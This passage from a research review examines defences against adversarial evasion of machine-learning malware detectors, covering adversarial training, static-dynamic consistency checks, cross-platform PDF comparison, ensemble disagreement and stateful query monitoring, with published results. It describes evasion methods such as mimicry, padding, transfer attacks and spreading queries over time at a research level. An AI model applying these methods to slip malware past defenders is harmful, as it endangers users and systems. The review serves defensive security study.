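|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, iMaxMA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 69.64 | 88.73 |
| Drebin, SMA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84.09 | 94.46 |
| Drebin, mimicry 1 | 54.91 | 54.91 | 90.27 | 94.18 |
| Drebin, mimicry 30 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 70.64 | 74.27 |
| Malscan, iMaxMA | 0.00 | 0.94 | 47.07 | 83.45 |
| Malscan, SMA | 0.00 | 0.90 | 78.36 | 97.48 |
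| Malscan, mimicry 1 | 49.32 | 49.32 | 82.48 | 83.68 |
| Malscan, mimicry 10 | 17.06 | 17.06 | 60.71 | 59.94 |
| Malscan, mimicry 30 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 52.48 | 53.68 |

Attack training alone provided much of the protection, while the detector alone provided almost none. Combining the two added a lot against gradient-based attacks, up to 36 percentage points on Malscan. Against mimicry on Malscan, the combination was within about one percentage point of attack training alone.

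The comparison is imperfect because AT-MaxMA learned from a different mixture of attacks, and on Drebin its training also gave altered samples a different weight. A test by Jafari and Shameli-Sendi separates the contributions of PAD-SMA's classifier and detector more directly. They ran their own oblivious attack on Malscan, with no limit on the number of changes. It fooled the classifier every time, so all the protection came from the detector, which flagged 96.68% of the samples. The ICNN detector without attack training flagged only 2.09%, so the detector's success depended on that training.

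The weights in the loss are consistent with this. Li and colleagues set the weight on the detector's error for altered samples (β₂) to 1.0, and the weight on the classifier's error (β₁) to 0.1 on Drebin and 0.01 on Malscan.

The detector also seems to learn, in part, to recognise malware in general. When Li and colleagues raised the share of validation files set aside from 1% to 10% on Drebin, PAD-SMA's F1 score on the remaining test files fell from 90.82% to 79.54%, although setting aside more doubtful files should raise it. They explain that training against attacks pushes the detector to score even unaltered malware higher than benign apps, so it mostly sets aside malware that the classifier would have caught. PAD-SMA may therefore flag a file because it looks malicious, whether or not anyone has manipulated it.

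### Mimicry with many benign samples

The mimicry attacker makes one altered version of the malware for each benign app it copies, and submits whichever version evades the system. On Malscan, the adaptive attack got 16% of the malware past PAD-SMA when it copied one benign app, 40% with ten and 46% with thirty. If each copy had an independent 16% chance of success, ten copies would get about 83% of the malware through. The lower observed rate suggests that some malicious apps are easy to disguise, while others stay recognisable whichever benign app the attacker copies.

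Mimicry, which copies benign apps and needs only the system's answers, not gradients, did better than every white-box attack in the study. The strongest white-box attack, iMaxMA, evaded PAD-SMA with less than 17% of the Malscan malware. If both attacks could make the same changes, the gradient-based attacks must have missed many alterations that would have worked, and a model trained on such attacks is not trained on the alterations they miss. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi later raised the adaptive success rate on Malscan to 94.56% with a better gradient-based attack and no limit on the changes.

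Li and colleagues tried two remedies on Drebin. Raising β₁ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased accuracy against mimicry with thirty apps from 74.27% to 85.27%, but lowered the F1 score on ordinary files to 78.06%. Ten more rounds of training on mimicry samples gave 83.64%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary files. A model that learns to reject mimicry samples may also reject some of the software they imitate, as Zhou and colleagues warned about their purifier.

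### Rebuilt apps and antivirus scanners

To test whether robustness in feature space carries over to real files, Li and colleagues rebuilt apps altered by the iMaxMA and SMA attacks and by mimicry with thirty benign samples. Rebuilding worked for 1,098 of 1,100 malicious apps from Drebin and about 2,790 of 3,100 from Malscan. They then tried to install a random 100 from each dataset on an emulator and used a tool that generates random user actions to check whether the apps still behaved as before. In the worst case, 65 of the 89 Drebin apps that could be installed passed, as did 58 of 84 from Malscan. Some of the altered apps were therefore probably no longer working malware, so getting them accepted would be of little use to an attacker.

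PAD-SMA withstood the rebuilt iMaxMA and SMA samples well but had limited success against mimicry, as it had in feature space. Li and colleagues also submitted the apps to VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus products. PAD-SMA detected more of the altered malware than McAfee, Symantec and Comodo and about as much as Microsoft, but not more than Avira or ESET-NOD32.

The attacker knew which features PAD-SMA uses but not which ones the scanners use, so the scanners faced an easier test. PAD-SMA's lead over some of them is therefore more impressive, and its failure to beat the best two is weaker evidence against it. The test apps also favour the scanners, because Malscan counts an app as malicious only if at least five scanners on VirusTotal had already flagged it. However, the comparison measures only how much malware each product detects, and PAD-SMA's lead over some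 scanners might shrink if they were allowed as many false positives as PAD-SMA.

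## Comparing independent views of one file: static, dynamic, parsers and voters

PAD's classifier and manipulation detector read the same 10,000 features, so an attacker who can shape those features controls the input to both. In consistency checking, a defender instead obtains two descriptions of a file from different sources and checks whether they fit together. If a file looks like a simple calculator but contacts a dozen remote servers when it runs, the mismatch is suspicious, even though calculators and programs that contact servers are both common. Feature squeezing is related, but the defender computes the second version of the input from the first, so an attacker who controls the first also controls the second.

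Consistency checking works only if two descriptions of an ordinary file usually agree and an attacker cannot easily change both so that they remain consistent. Many studies have shown that a second description adds information, for instance by catching malware that the first one misses. Far fewer have tested whether disagreement remains a useful signal when the attacker can influence both descriptions.

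### What a file contains and what it does

The most natural views to compare are the static and the dynamic. A detector can list what a program could do, judging by its permissions, function calls and network addresses, then list what it did in a sandbox, and look for capabilities that appear in only one list.

Manipulation can create mismatches between the static and dynamic views in either direction. An attacker who adds permissions the app never uses, or code that never runs, creates capabilities that appear in the file but not in the run. The office app that Chen and colleagues examined, with its seven unused permissions, is an example. Packing has the opposite effect. A packer compresses or encrypts a program, which unpacks itself in memory when it starts. *Using Static and Dynamic Malware features to perform Malware Ascription* (2021) describes packers as a way to hide a program's contents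 from static analysis. A packed program may show almost no functions in the file and then call hundreds of them when it runs.

Benign software produces the same mismatches. Legitimate developers also pack their programs to make them smaller or harder to copy, and many programs download parts of themselves after installation. A short automated run exercises only a fraction of what a program can do, because nobody logs in, opens every menu or waits for monthly tasks to run. A check that flagged every unused permission would flag more than half of Android apps, according to the finding Chen and colleagues cited.

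Counting the mismatches between an app's code and its sandbox run is not enough to detect manipulation. Suppose a benign app's code refers to 20 sensitive functions and a sandbox run triggers 5 of them. A malicious app refers to 10 and triggers 5, and its author adds references to 10 more that never run. Both apps now refer to 20 functions and trigger 5, so no threshold on the number of mismatches can separate them. The detector would need a model of which functions normally go unused in this kind of app, and an attacker can again imitate what is normal.

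The attacker can also influence the run. *Trident* (2026) notes that malware authors commonly try to evade sandboxes, and that malware which succeeds will not show its malicious behaviour there. If a padded file also shows little activity during the run, its dynamic description looks like that of a benign program waiting for its user and does not contradict the file's benign appearance.

Few published studies test static-dynamic mismatch as a sign of manipulation against attacks and report error rates. Most researchers who use both kinds of analysis do so to classify files better. *Trident*, for example, compares a boosted-tree classifier trained on EMBER's static features with a system that applies rules to recorded behaviour and uses a large language model. On malware families new to both, the static classifier missed a larger share in 11 of 12 months. On families already seen, the behaviour-based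 system missed between 3% and 7% every month, and its lead was larger in the later months. Static analysis still works on files that crash in the sandbox or evade it. This is good evidence that the two kinds of analysis complement each other, but the comparison covers ordinary changes in malware over time, not files altered to fool a classifier.

### A Windows detector with three kinds of analysis

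The most current evidence on how such a combination holds up under attack comes from Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. Vendors disclose little about how their products work inside, so the researchers built their own system, OBELISK, on the model that commercial products are thought to follow. It has three levels:

1. **Signatures.** A set of 236 public patterns identifies known malware, and a list of 2,648 Windows system files identifies known benign software.
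2. **Static model.** Boosted trees classify the remaining files from EMBER features.
3. **Dynamic model.** A neural network called Nebula reads a report of what the program did in an emulator, which is software that imitates Windows.

In the standard version, any file that the static model does not classify as malicious goes to the dynamic model, which makes the final decision. This is conservative mode, with the dynamic model acting as the manipulation detector.

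The standard version is slow because it must emulate every benign program that is not on the list, which takes about 8 seconds per file. Ponte and colleagues built faster versions that run a file only when the static model's prediction is uncertain. If p is the static model's probability that a file is malicious, the system accepts the file when p ≤ δ, blocks it when p ≥ 1 − δ, and runs it otherwise. They tried twelve values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037. With the largest δ, the version that was fastest to train still detected about 96% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of about 1%.

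The attacks altered 700 malware samples by inserting non-executing sections copied from benign programs or by appending bytes to the end of the file. Some attackers knew nothing about the system, and others knew the signatures, the static model or both. An attack on a sample counted as successful if any of its altered variants got past the system.

The signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks on the standard version when the attacker ignored them, but only about 25% when the attacker knew them and avoided content that would trigger them. Some of the copied sections matched a signature, so the signatures were partly detecting manipulation by accident.

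Neither attack changes what a program does when it runs, so a model that reads only behaviour should give almost the same verdict before and after the alteration. Yet Ponte and colleagues found that the dynamic model rarely stopped samples that had evaded the static level, and that it helped only when trained on all 67,611 available reports. The version trained on the fewest reports, 3,373, stopped practically nothing. The dynamic model probably fails on many of these programs even without manipulation, since Ponte and colleagues also found it less accurate than the static model on ordinary files.

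The faster versions have an additional weakness because they run a file only when the static model is in doubt. An attacker who makes that model confident enough, with p below δ, gets the file accepted without a run. The standard version was the most robust against almost all the attackers because it has no such shortcut. Among the faster versions, robustness was best at intermediate values of δ, around 0.003 to 0.005.

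These figures probably overstate the system's performance. None of the attacks targeted the dynamic model, because the researchers found no well-maintained public tools for doing so, and none used the whole system's output to improve the altered files. The results also exclude files that the system could not analyse. About a fifth of the training files produced no usable emulator report, and a deployed system would have to decide what to do with such files. Blocking them would also block benign software, while accepting them would give attackers a reason to make files that crash the emulator. The system must also spend time running altered files that evade the first two levels, and Ponte and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit this to overload the dynamic level.

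### Running one file in several environments

Sandbox evasion, which undermines the comparison of static and dynamic descriptions, can itself become a signal. A defender runs the same file in an environment that malware can easily recognise as an analysis system, such as an emulator, and in one that it can't, such as an ordinary physical computer. If the program does nothing in the emulator but begins to encrypt documents on the physical computer, the difference reveals the evasion. Balzarotti and colleagues worked on this comparison in 2010, as did the BareCloud project in 2014.

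The comparison has to tolerate some differences, because two runs of a benign program are rarely identical. The runs happen at different times, servers return different responses, and some programs generate random file names. Some benign programs also don't run in a virtual machine, for example to protect their licences.

An attacker can avoid the signal by making the malware behave the same way in both environments. Some malware waits for a certain time or event before it acts, and if that trigger occurs in neither environment, the two runs agree. Analysts usually keep each run short, which makes waiting easier. The method detects malware that hides from analysis, but a file can evade a static classifier without hiding. Padding, for example, adds content that never executes, so it affects neither run.

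### Parsers and platforms

PDF documents also allow such a comparison. A detector usually extracts a document's contents with its own parser, the component that splits a file into its parts, while the victim opens the document in a program such as Adobe Reader. According to *PlatPal* (Xu and Kim, 2017), Carmony and colleagues showed in 2016 that detectors' parsers make oversimplified assumptions about the PDF format and can therefore miss malicious content that the victim's program would process. A defender could run both the detector's parser and the victim's, and treat content that only one of them finds as suspicious.

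Xu and Kim avoided the problem by using Adobe Reader itself. Their system, PlatPal, opens a document in the same version of Reader on Windows and on a Mac and compares what happens. Malicious documents usually take control of the computer by exploiting a bug in Reader. The exploit depends on details that differ between the two systems, such as memory layout, system call numbers, the libraries that Reader loads, and the format of executable files. When they opened a published exploit from 2012 in Reader 10.1.4, it took over the Windows machine and did nothing visible on the Mac.

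PlatPal compares two sets of records:

- **Inside Reader**, it records the objects that Reader extracts from the document, the tree it builds from them, each script statement with its result, and the events that occur while the page is drawn.
- **On the computer**, it records which files Reader opens or changes, which remote addresses it contacts, which programs it starts, and whether it crashes.

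PlatPal compares internal records as well as visible effects because an attacker who knows about the comparison may make the visible effects match. A document can check which system Reader is running on, or carry a separate exploit for each system. PlatPal therefore executes scripts one statement at a time, so the comparison shows any statement that returns different results on the two systems.

PlatPal found no differences for any of 1,030 benign documents. Of 320 malicious documents that exploited 16 vulnerabilities, 209 behaved differently on the two systems and another 34 crashed Reader on both. The remaining 77, or 24%, went undetected. Some of these targeted one old version of Reader, and others failed to start any malicious activity, so there was nothing to detect. Zero false alarms in 1,030 documents is a good result, but it is still consistent with a true rate of 0.3%, or about 300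 false alarms per 100,000 benign documents.

PlatPal is the clearest case in which the difficulty of making both descriptions agree doesn't depend on a model. Adding benign-looking content doesn't help, because no classifier scores the document. The attacker needs an exploit that has the same effects, and leaves the same internal records, on two operating systems. Xu and Kim still list ways a document could detect where it is running, and acknowledge that there may be others they have not discovered, such as the timing of operations. They wrote in 2017 that documents that adapt to the platform were rare in their collection, so their tests are weak evidence of how well PlatPal would work if attackers had a reason to write more such documents.

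The idea suits files that are meant to look the same everywhere, but not ordinary programs, because a Windows program does not normally run on a Mac.

### Disagreement among the voters of one model

A defender can also look for disagreement inside a single classifier, if that classifier is an ensemble, which is a group of models that vote. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, tested this on PDFrate, a random forest that classifies PDF documents by 202 features of their structure and metadata. Each tree learns from a random part of the training data and chooses among random subsets of the features. Near the training data the trees mostly agree, but farther away each has to extrapolate, and they extrapolate differently. Smutz and Stavrou measure agreement as

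A = 2 · |v − 0.5|

where v is the share of trees that vote malicious. If all trees agree, A is 1, and if they split evenly, A is 0. The system calls a document uncertain when A is below 0.5, which happens when between 25% and 75% of the trees vote malicious.

PDFrate rarely labelled documents in ordinary traffic uncertain. The test used 100,000 documents from a real network, of which 273 were malicious. The Contagio version of PDFrate, trained on 10,000 public documents, labelled 1,611 benign documents (1.6%) uncertain. The University version, trained on more than 100,000 documents, labelled 455 uncertain. Neither version classified any of the malicious documents as benign. But only 19 malicious documents fell into Contagio's uncertain range, so almost 99% of the documents it labelled uncertain were benign.

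Those documents were useful for retraining. In a separate set of 10,000 documents, 200 had scores above 25%. When the researchers added just these to the training data with their correct labels, the number of benign documents in the uncertain range fell from 1,611 to 209, which was about as good as adding all 10,000.

Two groups of attacks tested the flag. Mimicry attacks add decoy elements to a malicious document. The attacker always knows the features, and in some versions also knows the training data, the type of classifier, or both. In reverse mimicry, the attacker starts from a benign document and inserts malicious content with as few changes as possible. The table uses the published counts for 100 documents per attack to show how many a simple majority vote would accept as benign, and how many get through when the system also holds back uncertain ones.

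| Attack | Version of PDFrate | Accepted by majority vote | Accepted with the uncertainty flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry, features known | Contagio | 72 | 2 |
| Mimicry, features and classifier known | Contagio | 85 | 7 |
| Mimicry, features and training data known | Contagio | 74 | 10 |
| Mimicry, all three known | Contagio | 95 | 33 |
| Reverse mimicry, program embedded | Contagio | 99 | 77 |
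| Reverse mimicry, script inserted | Contagio | 97 | 30 |
| Reverse mimicry, PDF embedded | Contagio | 100 | 93 |
| Reverse mimicry, program embedded | University | 4 | 0 |
| Reverse mimicry, script inserted | University | 22 | 0 |
| Reverse mimicry, PDF embedded | University | 100 | 81 |

The flag made a large difference against attackers with partial knowledge, but a better training set helped as much. Conservative mode accepts a document only if at most 25% of the trees vote malicious, compared with less than 50% under a majority vote. The flag is therefore equivalent to a stricter threshold on the same score, which makes it less of a second opinion than it seems. An attacker who already pushes that score as low as possible needs only more of the same changes, and this is roughly what the fully informed mimicry attack did. It imitated many benign documents and kept whichever result scored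 best on a replica of PDFrate. Smutz and Stavrou say that the method cannot identify strong mimicry, where the votes are distributed much as they are for benign documents.

More voters would not help against the attack with an embedded PDF, because they all depend on the same feature extractor. The malicious document sits in a compressed part of the benign one, which PDFrate does not unpack, so the trees vote almost unanimously on the features of the benign document. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the embedded document, the two versions of PDFrate gave it scores of 97.6% and 100%.

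Comparing parsers would probably catch what the voters miss here. Adobe Reader opens the embedded document, but PDFrate's extractor does not find it. The mimicry attack creates the opposite mismatch, because its decoys sit in unused space that a normal reader ignores but PDFrate's simple text search picks up. Checking that both extract the same elements would flag both attacks, whichever features the attacker copied. Smutz and Stavrou did not test such a check, and it would also flag benign documents from software that does not follow the PDF standard closely.

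They also built a random forest on 891 features for Drebin's Android apps and report that it marked most novel attacks as uncertain. These attacks came from malware families the model had not seen, so the result concerns new malware more than manipulated malware. In experiments with ensembles of support vector machines, they found that giving each voter a random subset of the features was crucial. Voters disagree about a manipulated sample mainly when they depend on different features.

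Voters of entirely different kinds are more independent, but combining them can produce many false positives. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) combined MalConv, a neural network that reads a Windows program's raw bytes, with a random forest on EMBER features and ssdeep, a tool that compares files by approximate fingerprints. Under a "minority rule", one malicious vote is enough to label a file malicious. On the sets of files altered to fool MalConv and the random forest, the false positive rates were 95.05% and 96.04% respectively. On the set aimed at ssdeep, the rule detected 99.5% of the malware but still had a false positive rate of 46.53%, only slightly higher than on unaltered files. According to the paper, one detector can decide the outcome, even if it is the one under attack. The benign programs in these sets had apparently also been altered so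 that the targeted detector called them malicious, so the rates near 95% do not apply to ordinary software, but they do show that under such a rule anyone who can fool one voter can cause a false alarm.

### Features an attacker can change and features it cannot

The voters in a random forest all use features that the attacker can influence. *Defending against Adversarial Malware Attacks on ML-based Android Malware Detection Systems* (He, Cavallaro and Ji, 2025) presents ADD, a system that separates the features an attacker can change from those they can't and checks whether the two groups are compatible. ADD works in conservative mode, checking only apps that the classifier has labelled benign.

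He et al. give the example of spyware disguised as a music app. An attacker cannot remove its audio-processing functions without breaking the app. To lower the malware score, an attack tool may add camera or location permissions because these affect the classifier most. Music apps rarely need them, so the added permissions do not match the rest of the app.

To find out which features an attacker can change, ADD applies each modification on a list of known ones to two almost empty apps made from Android Studio's standard templates. It then records which features change. For a version of Drebin with 10,000 features, ADD found 226 changeable features and treats the other 9,774 as fixed.

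Two neural networks then convert the parts into lists of 32 numbers each. The score is the distance between them:

D(x) = ‖ E₁(changeable features of x) − E₂(fixed features of x) ‖

E₁ and E₂ are the two networks. He and colleagues train them so that D is small for benign apps, larger for malware, and largest for manipulated malware. They create the manipulated malware by randomly altering the changeable features of malware from the training data until the classifier labels it benign, without using a real attack tool. (The published formula for this part of the training swaps the two scores, presumably a misprint, and would make D smaller for manipulated malware than for ordinary malware.) The threshold is set so that D exceeds it for a chosen share, such as 5%, of correctly accepted benign apps.

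The evaluation used 135,859 benign and 15,778 malicious apps from 2016 to 2018 and four classifiers: Drebin, a neural network version of Drebin, APIGraph and MaMaDroid. Three attack tools altered real apps and could submit each one to the classifier up to ten times. With the threshold set at 5%, ADD stopped 89% to 98% of the altered apps that had evaded the classifier, depending on the classifier, the tool and how the data were split. At 1%, it stopped 47% to 93%, and the lowest figures came from tests on apps newer than the training data, where concept drift plays a part.

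ADD did better than the variational autoencoder of Li, Zhou and colleagues, which stopped between 53% and 82% of the samples from AdvDroidZero, one of the tools. It also did much better than adversarial training, which stopped between 2% and 47%. The comparison with adversarial training is a little unfair, because He and colleagues trained the classifiers on the same randomly altered malware rather than on samples from a strong attack.

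Like PAD's detector, ADD also flags ordinary, unmanipulated malware. At the 5% threshold, it caught between 40% and 82% of the ordinary malware that the classifiers had missed. This is useful, but ADD also blocks benign apps. For Drebin on the newer apps, it would wrongly block about four benign apps for every piece of ordinary malware it recovers, if benign software is as common as in the whole collection.

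He and colleagues also tested ADD on apps altered to evade commercial antivirus products. They modified 1,000 malicious apps and kept those that fewer VirusTotal engines detected afterward. Since the products' internals are secret, they used a version of ADD trained on their own classifiers. At the 5% threshold, it flagged at least 96% of these apps, except when the malware came from 2022, when it flagged between 76% and 79%. Since ADD also flags much unaltered malware, it would probably have flagged some of these apps before the changes.

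The two tests with adaptive attackers are the most important. In one, AdvDroidZero received the combined verdict of the classifier and ADD as feedback. In the other, the attacker could also read ADD's score, so the tool made ten altered versions of each app and submitted the one with the lowest score. Each test used 100 malicious apps and ten submissions per app. The table shows the attack success rate in percent at the 5% threshold for the tests on newer apps. The second column is calculated from AdvDroidZero's published success rate and the share of its samples that ADD stopped.

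| Classifier | Oblivious attack, no ADD | Oblivious attack, with ADD | Adaptive, combined verdict | Adaptive, lowest of ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 63.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Drebin, neural network | 71.3 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| APIGraph | 73.4 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| MaMaDroid | 93.5 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 12.0 |

Against the two Drebin classifiers, the adaptive attacks did no better than the oblivious one, allowing for the small samples. ADD may leave an attacker very little room, or these attacks may have made poor use of what they knew. The set-up gives some support to the second explanation. An attacker who gets only a yes or no for each of ten submissions learns very little. Choosing the best of ten versions is also much weaker than searching for changes that lower the score, because AdvDroidZero produced all ten without using the score. For this test, the researchers also chose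 only malware that ADD flagged before any alteration, which excluded the apps that would have been easiest to get past it.

He and colleagues argue that any attacker faces a trade-off, because the features that lower the malware score most are unlikely to suit the app. This is plausible, and it resembles the choice between one rare feature and three common ones in the worked example. The size of the trade-off depends on how many of the 226 changeable features both suit a given app and lower its score. Finding out would take an attack that searches for features meeting both conditions.

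The fixed features can also change. ADD treats them as fixed because a particular list of modifications leaves them alone in two empty apps. The list comes from the earlier work by He and colleagues that produced AdvDroidZero, so ADD is closely matched to that tool's limits. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, which inserts whole slices of code from other apps, may change features outside the 226, and it was not among the three tools tested. A malware author can also choose the fixed features at the start by hiding the harmful code in a copy of a real music app, whose features already fit together. Reverse mimicry does this with PDF documents, and it was the attack that PDFrate's voters handled worst.

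## Watching a series of submissions for an attack in progress

In He and colleagues' tests, the attack tools could submit each app up to ten times, and ADD judged each version on its own. Black-box attackers often submit repeatedly because they can learn whether a change helped only from the classifier's answers. All the versions contain the same malicious program, so a defender who keeps a record of submissions might notice the attack before it succeeds. Researchers call this approach stateful detection and each submission a query.

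### How the history works for images

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed the first defence of this kind. It is designed for an image classifier that customers use online through an account, and it has four steps.

1. The service saves each customer's queries for a limited time. Instead of the image itself, it stores 256 numbers from a neural network trained to give similar images similar numbers.
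2. For each new query, it calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar queries in that customer's history.
3. It raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold, set so that 0.1% of the training images would trigger it if they arrived in random order.
4. It clears the history and closes the account, perhaps after a random delay so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the alarm.

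Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, and the other needed 325,200 and set off 6,377. Both set off one alarm for every 51 queries, about as often as a detector that needs 50 earlier queries can raise one. The attacker has to open a new account after each alarm, so the defence makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

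*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) pools all customers' queries because it assumes that attackers can open as many accounts as they like. It rounds an image's pixel values, cuts the image into segments and converts them into hashes, which are short codes that do not reveal the original. If enough of a new image's hashes match those of an earlier image, the service refuses to classify the new one. Looking up hashes takes about the same time however many queries are stored, and the service empties the store every day or two. Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries, and none succeeded when the service refused every query it flagged.

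### MalProtect's threat indicators

Similarity is harder to measure for malware, because padding can give two versions of the same program very different feature lists. Comparing the files themselves has not worked well either. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) tested ssdeep and two similar fingerprinting tools on altered Windows malware, and gave the defender a stored copy of every original. More than half of the attacks succeeded when thresholds were set for a 1% false positive rate, and nearly all did at 0.1%.

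Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, combined several measures for this reason. MalProtect stores the yes/no feature lists of the latest 10,000 queries from all users, and the oldest drops out when a new one arrives. For each new file it computes six scores, called threat indicators. Each compares a quantity with a baseline:

score = (quantity − baseline) / baseline

For indicator 1 the sign is reversed, because a small difference is the suspicious result.

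| Indicator | Quantity for the new file | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | number of features that differ from the most similar file in the history | average difference between training files |
| 2 | most features shared with any file in the history | average number shared by training files |
| 3A | number of features the file has | average in the training data |
| 3B | number of features the file has | average in the history plus three standard deviations |
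| 4A | reconstruction error of an autoencoder | largest error in the training data |
| 4B | reconstruction error of an autoencoder | average in the history plus three standard deviations |

Suppose training apps have 50 features on average, and two of them share 20 and differ in 60 on average. An attacker submits a malicious app with 50 features, then a version with 10 more, so indicator 1 is (60 − 10) / 60, or 0.83. If the attacker adds 100 features instead, indicator 1 drops to −0.67 and the two versions no longer look alike. But they still share the original 50 features, so indicator 2 stays at 1.5, and indicator 3A rises from 0.2 to 2.0 because the second version is larger.

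A small decision model, either a logistic regression or a neural network, turns the six scores into one verdict. Rashid and Such trained it on more than 1,000 examples they made by simulating ordinary use and attacks. In conservative mode, if the model detects an attack, MalProtect returns the label "malicious" without consulting the classifier. The attacker sees an ordinary verdict and isn't told that the attack was detected.

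### Results on Android and Windows

Rashid and Such used two Android collections, AndroZoo and Drebin, and a Windows collection called SLEIPNIR, each with equal numbers of benign and malicious files. For each collection, they tried to disguise about 230 malicious samples by copying features from benign programs. They edited the samples' feature lists without rebuilding the files, and reversed any change that would have broken the program.

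The black-box attacker chose benign features at random. The grey-box attacker had the training data and started with the features most common in benign software. The table gives the grey-box attack success rate in percent, averaged over six classifiers that already had some other defence. "Distance only" raises an alarm when a file differs from an earlier one in fewer than ten features. PRADA, designed to stop people from copying a model by querying it, checks whether the distances between queries follow a normal distribution.

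| Collection | No history | Distance only | PRADA | Chen, Carlini and Wagner | MalProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 84 | 57.5 | 46.9 | 37.5 | 13 |
| SLEIPNIR | 94 | 43.8 | 19.3 | 50.3 | 5 |
| Drebin | 91 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 69.9 | 6 |

The first column gives peak values and the last gives MalProtect's best results, so the comparison slightly favours MalProtect, but the gap is large. MalProtect flagged an attack after two to six queries on average. Against the black-box attacker, it let through at most about 18% of the samples, while the older defences let through more than 60% in most cases.

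MalProtect's false positive rate stayed close to that of the classifier alone, whereas PRADA's was very high on nearly all the collections. But the benign files in this test were separate programs drawn at random. A developer who submits ten builds of one app in an afternoon also produces a series of near-copies, and the test did not measure this case separately.

Rashid and Such also measured how much each indicator influenced the decision model. Indicator 4A had the most influence for all three collections with both models, and the similarity indicators had less. But 4A is an autoencoder check that compares one file with the training data, so a defender could run it on a single file without the history. Much of MalProtect's success may therefore come from recognising unusual files, and there is no published comparison with a version that lacks the history.

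At each step, the attacks added a random number of benign features, up to the whole list the attacker had collected. Few real programs have so many features at once, so the attacks were likely to produce unusual files.

### Attackers who adapt

To test an attacker who knows how MalProtect works, Rashid and Such limited how many features the attack could add in one step and had it remove some of the app's features, so that successive versions looked less alike. This was possible only on the Android collections. The attack's success rate did not rise significantly, and sometimes fell as the attack removed more features, probably because it was discarding the benign features it needed.

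This is weak evidence that MalProtect is robust. Rashid and Such assume the attacker has complete knowledge, but their attack never calculates an indicator score or searches for changes that keep the scores low. An attacker with complete knowledge could also run copies of the classifier and MalProtect privately and submit only the finished file. Later citations do not add independent evidence. In *EGAMA-RC*, for example, Nti (2026) presents MalProtect as a model of rigorous testing and repeats its reported results without rerunning it.

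Researchers have tested stateful defences for images much more rigorously. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, pointed out that an attacker can learn something about a defence's rule from each refusal. They built attacks that use the refusals to work out how different queries must be to avoid being refused, then continue the search with queries at least that different. Against Blacklight, the best attack's success rate rose from 0% to 99% on one image collection and 100% on the other two. Each of the other defences they tested, including that of Chen, Carlini and Wagner, also failed against at least one attack. The extra queries would cost an attacker about $1 to $18 at commercial prices.

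When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight's threshold stricter by raising it from 0.5 to 0.7, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses the trade-off between detection and false positives mathematically and derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of similarity measures.

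Feng and colleagues' four targets included IIoT-SDA, a 2022 malware defence for industrial devices, but not MalProtect. IIoT-SDA arranges a program's code as a grid of numbers and compares grids much as Chen, Carlini and Wagner compare images. Three adaptive attacks on it succeeded every time. However, IIoT-SDA was already weak, since one ordinary attack had succeeded in 91% of cases, and the attacks altered the grid without checking that a working program could produce it.

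Attacks designed for images don't transfer directly to yes/no features. Rashid and Such tried three of them, and none evaded the classifier once they had rounded the features to 0 or 1 and reversed the forbidden changes. But Feng and colleagues adapted the idea of learning from refusals to text, where an attacker must also change whole units rather than make slight adjustments, and reached 78% success against Blacklight in a preliminary test. MalProtect reveals less to an attacker than Blacklight because it returns a normal label instead of a refusal, but nobody has measured how much that helps.

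A newer design looks at how the classifier's scores change over time. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, observed that Blacklight flags stills from a surveillance camera, which are nearly identical but harmless. Their system first collects similar queries, using a loose threshold, and then tests whether the scores of successive queries are correlated. Scores in an attack usually are, because each query builds on the last answer. On a mixture of attacks, camera stills and unrelated images, the reported false positive rate averaged 6% or less, compared with 31% to 42% for Blacklight's default settings. Lee and colleagues also report that the system withstood the adaptive attacks of Feng and colleagues.

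The same test might separate a developer's successive builds from an attacker's versions, but it needs at least 15 similar queries, and attacks on malware classifiers can be shorter. He and colleagues allowed only ten queries, and *DroidBreaker* (2026) measures attacks on Android classifiers with budgets of at most 40. Strengthening the classifier would make the series longer and easier to spot. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining against an attack raised the number of queries the attacker needed by two orders of magnitude.

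### Attackers who leave no series

In a transfer attack, the attacker does all the testing on a substitute model and submits only the finished file, so the defender never receives a series of submissions. Chen, Carlini and Wagner state that their approach by definition cannot detect such attacks, and they recommend combining it with a defence against transferred attacks. This limitation matters for Android malware because the gradient-based attack that always evaded DeepDrebin was a transfer attack. MalProtect may catch some of these files with its single-file indicators, but the submission history does not help.

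An attacker can also combine the two methods. *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (2023), which introduced the BagAmmo attack, found that a substitute model trained on the target's outputs reduced the number of queries in almost all cases.

Other attackers spread their queries out. Rashid and Such acknowledge that someone could wait until earlier versions have left MalProtect's history, but consider this less practical because the attacker would have to know how long the history is. An attacker who waits a long time doesn't need to know its length. According to *MalFox* (2020), the scanning service VirusTotal handled about a million submissions a day, and at that rate a history of 10,000 queries would cover about 14 minutes.

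Spreading queries over time delays a malware author much less than it delays someone attacking an image classifier. Li, Shan and colleagues estimated that the fastest successful attack on Blacklight needs so many queries that it would take about three years if the attacker waited for each daily reset. A 40-query attack on an Android classifier would take less than six weeks at one query a day.

### What the service has to store and share

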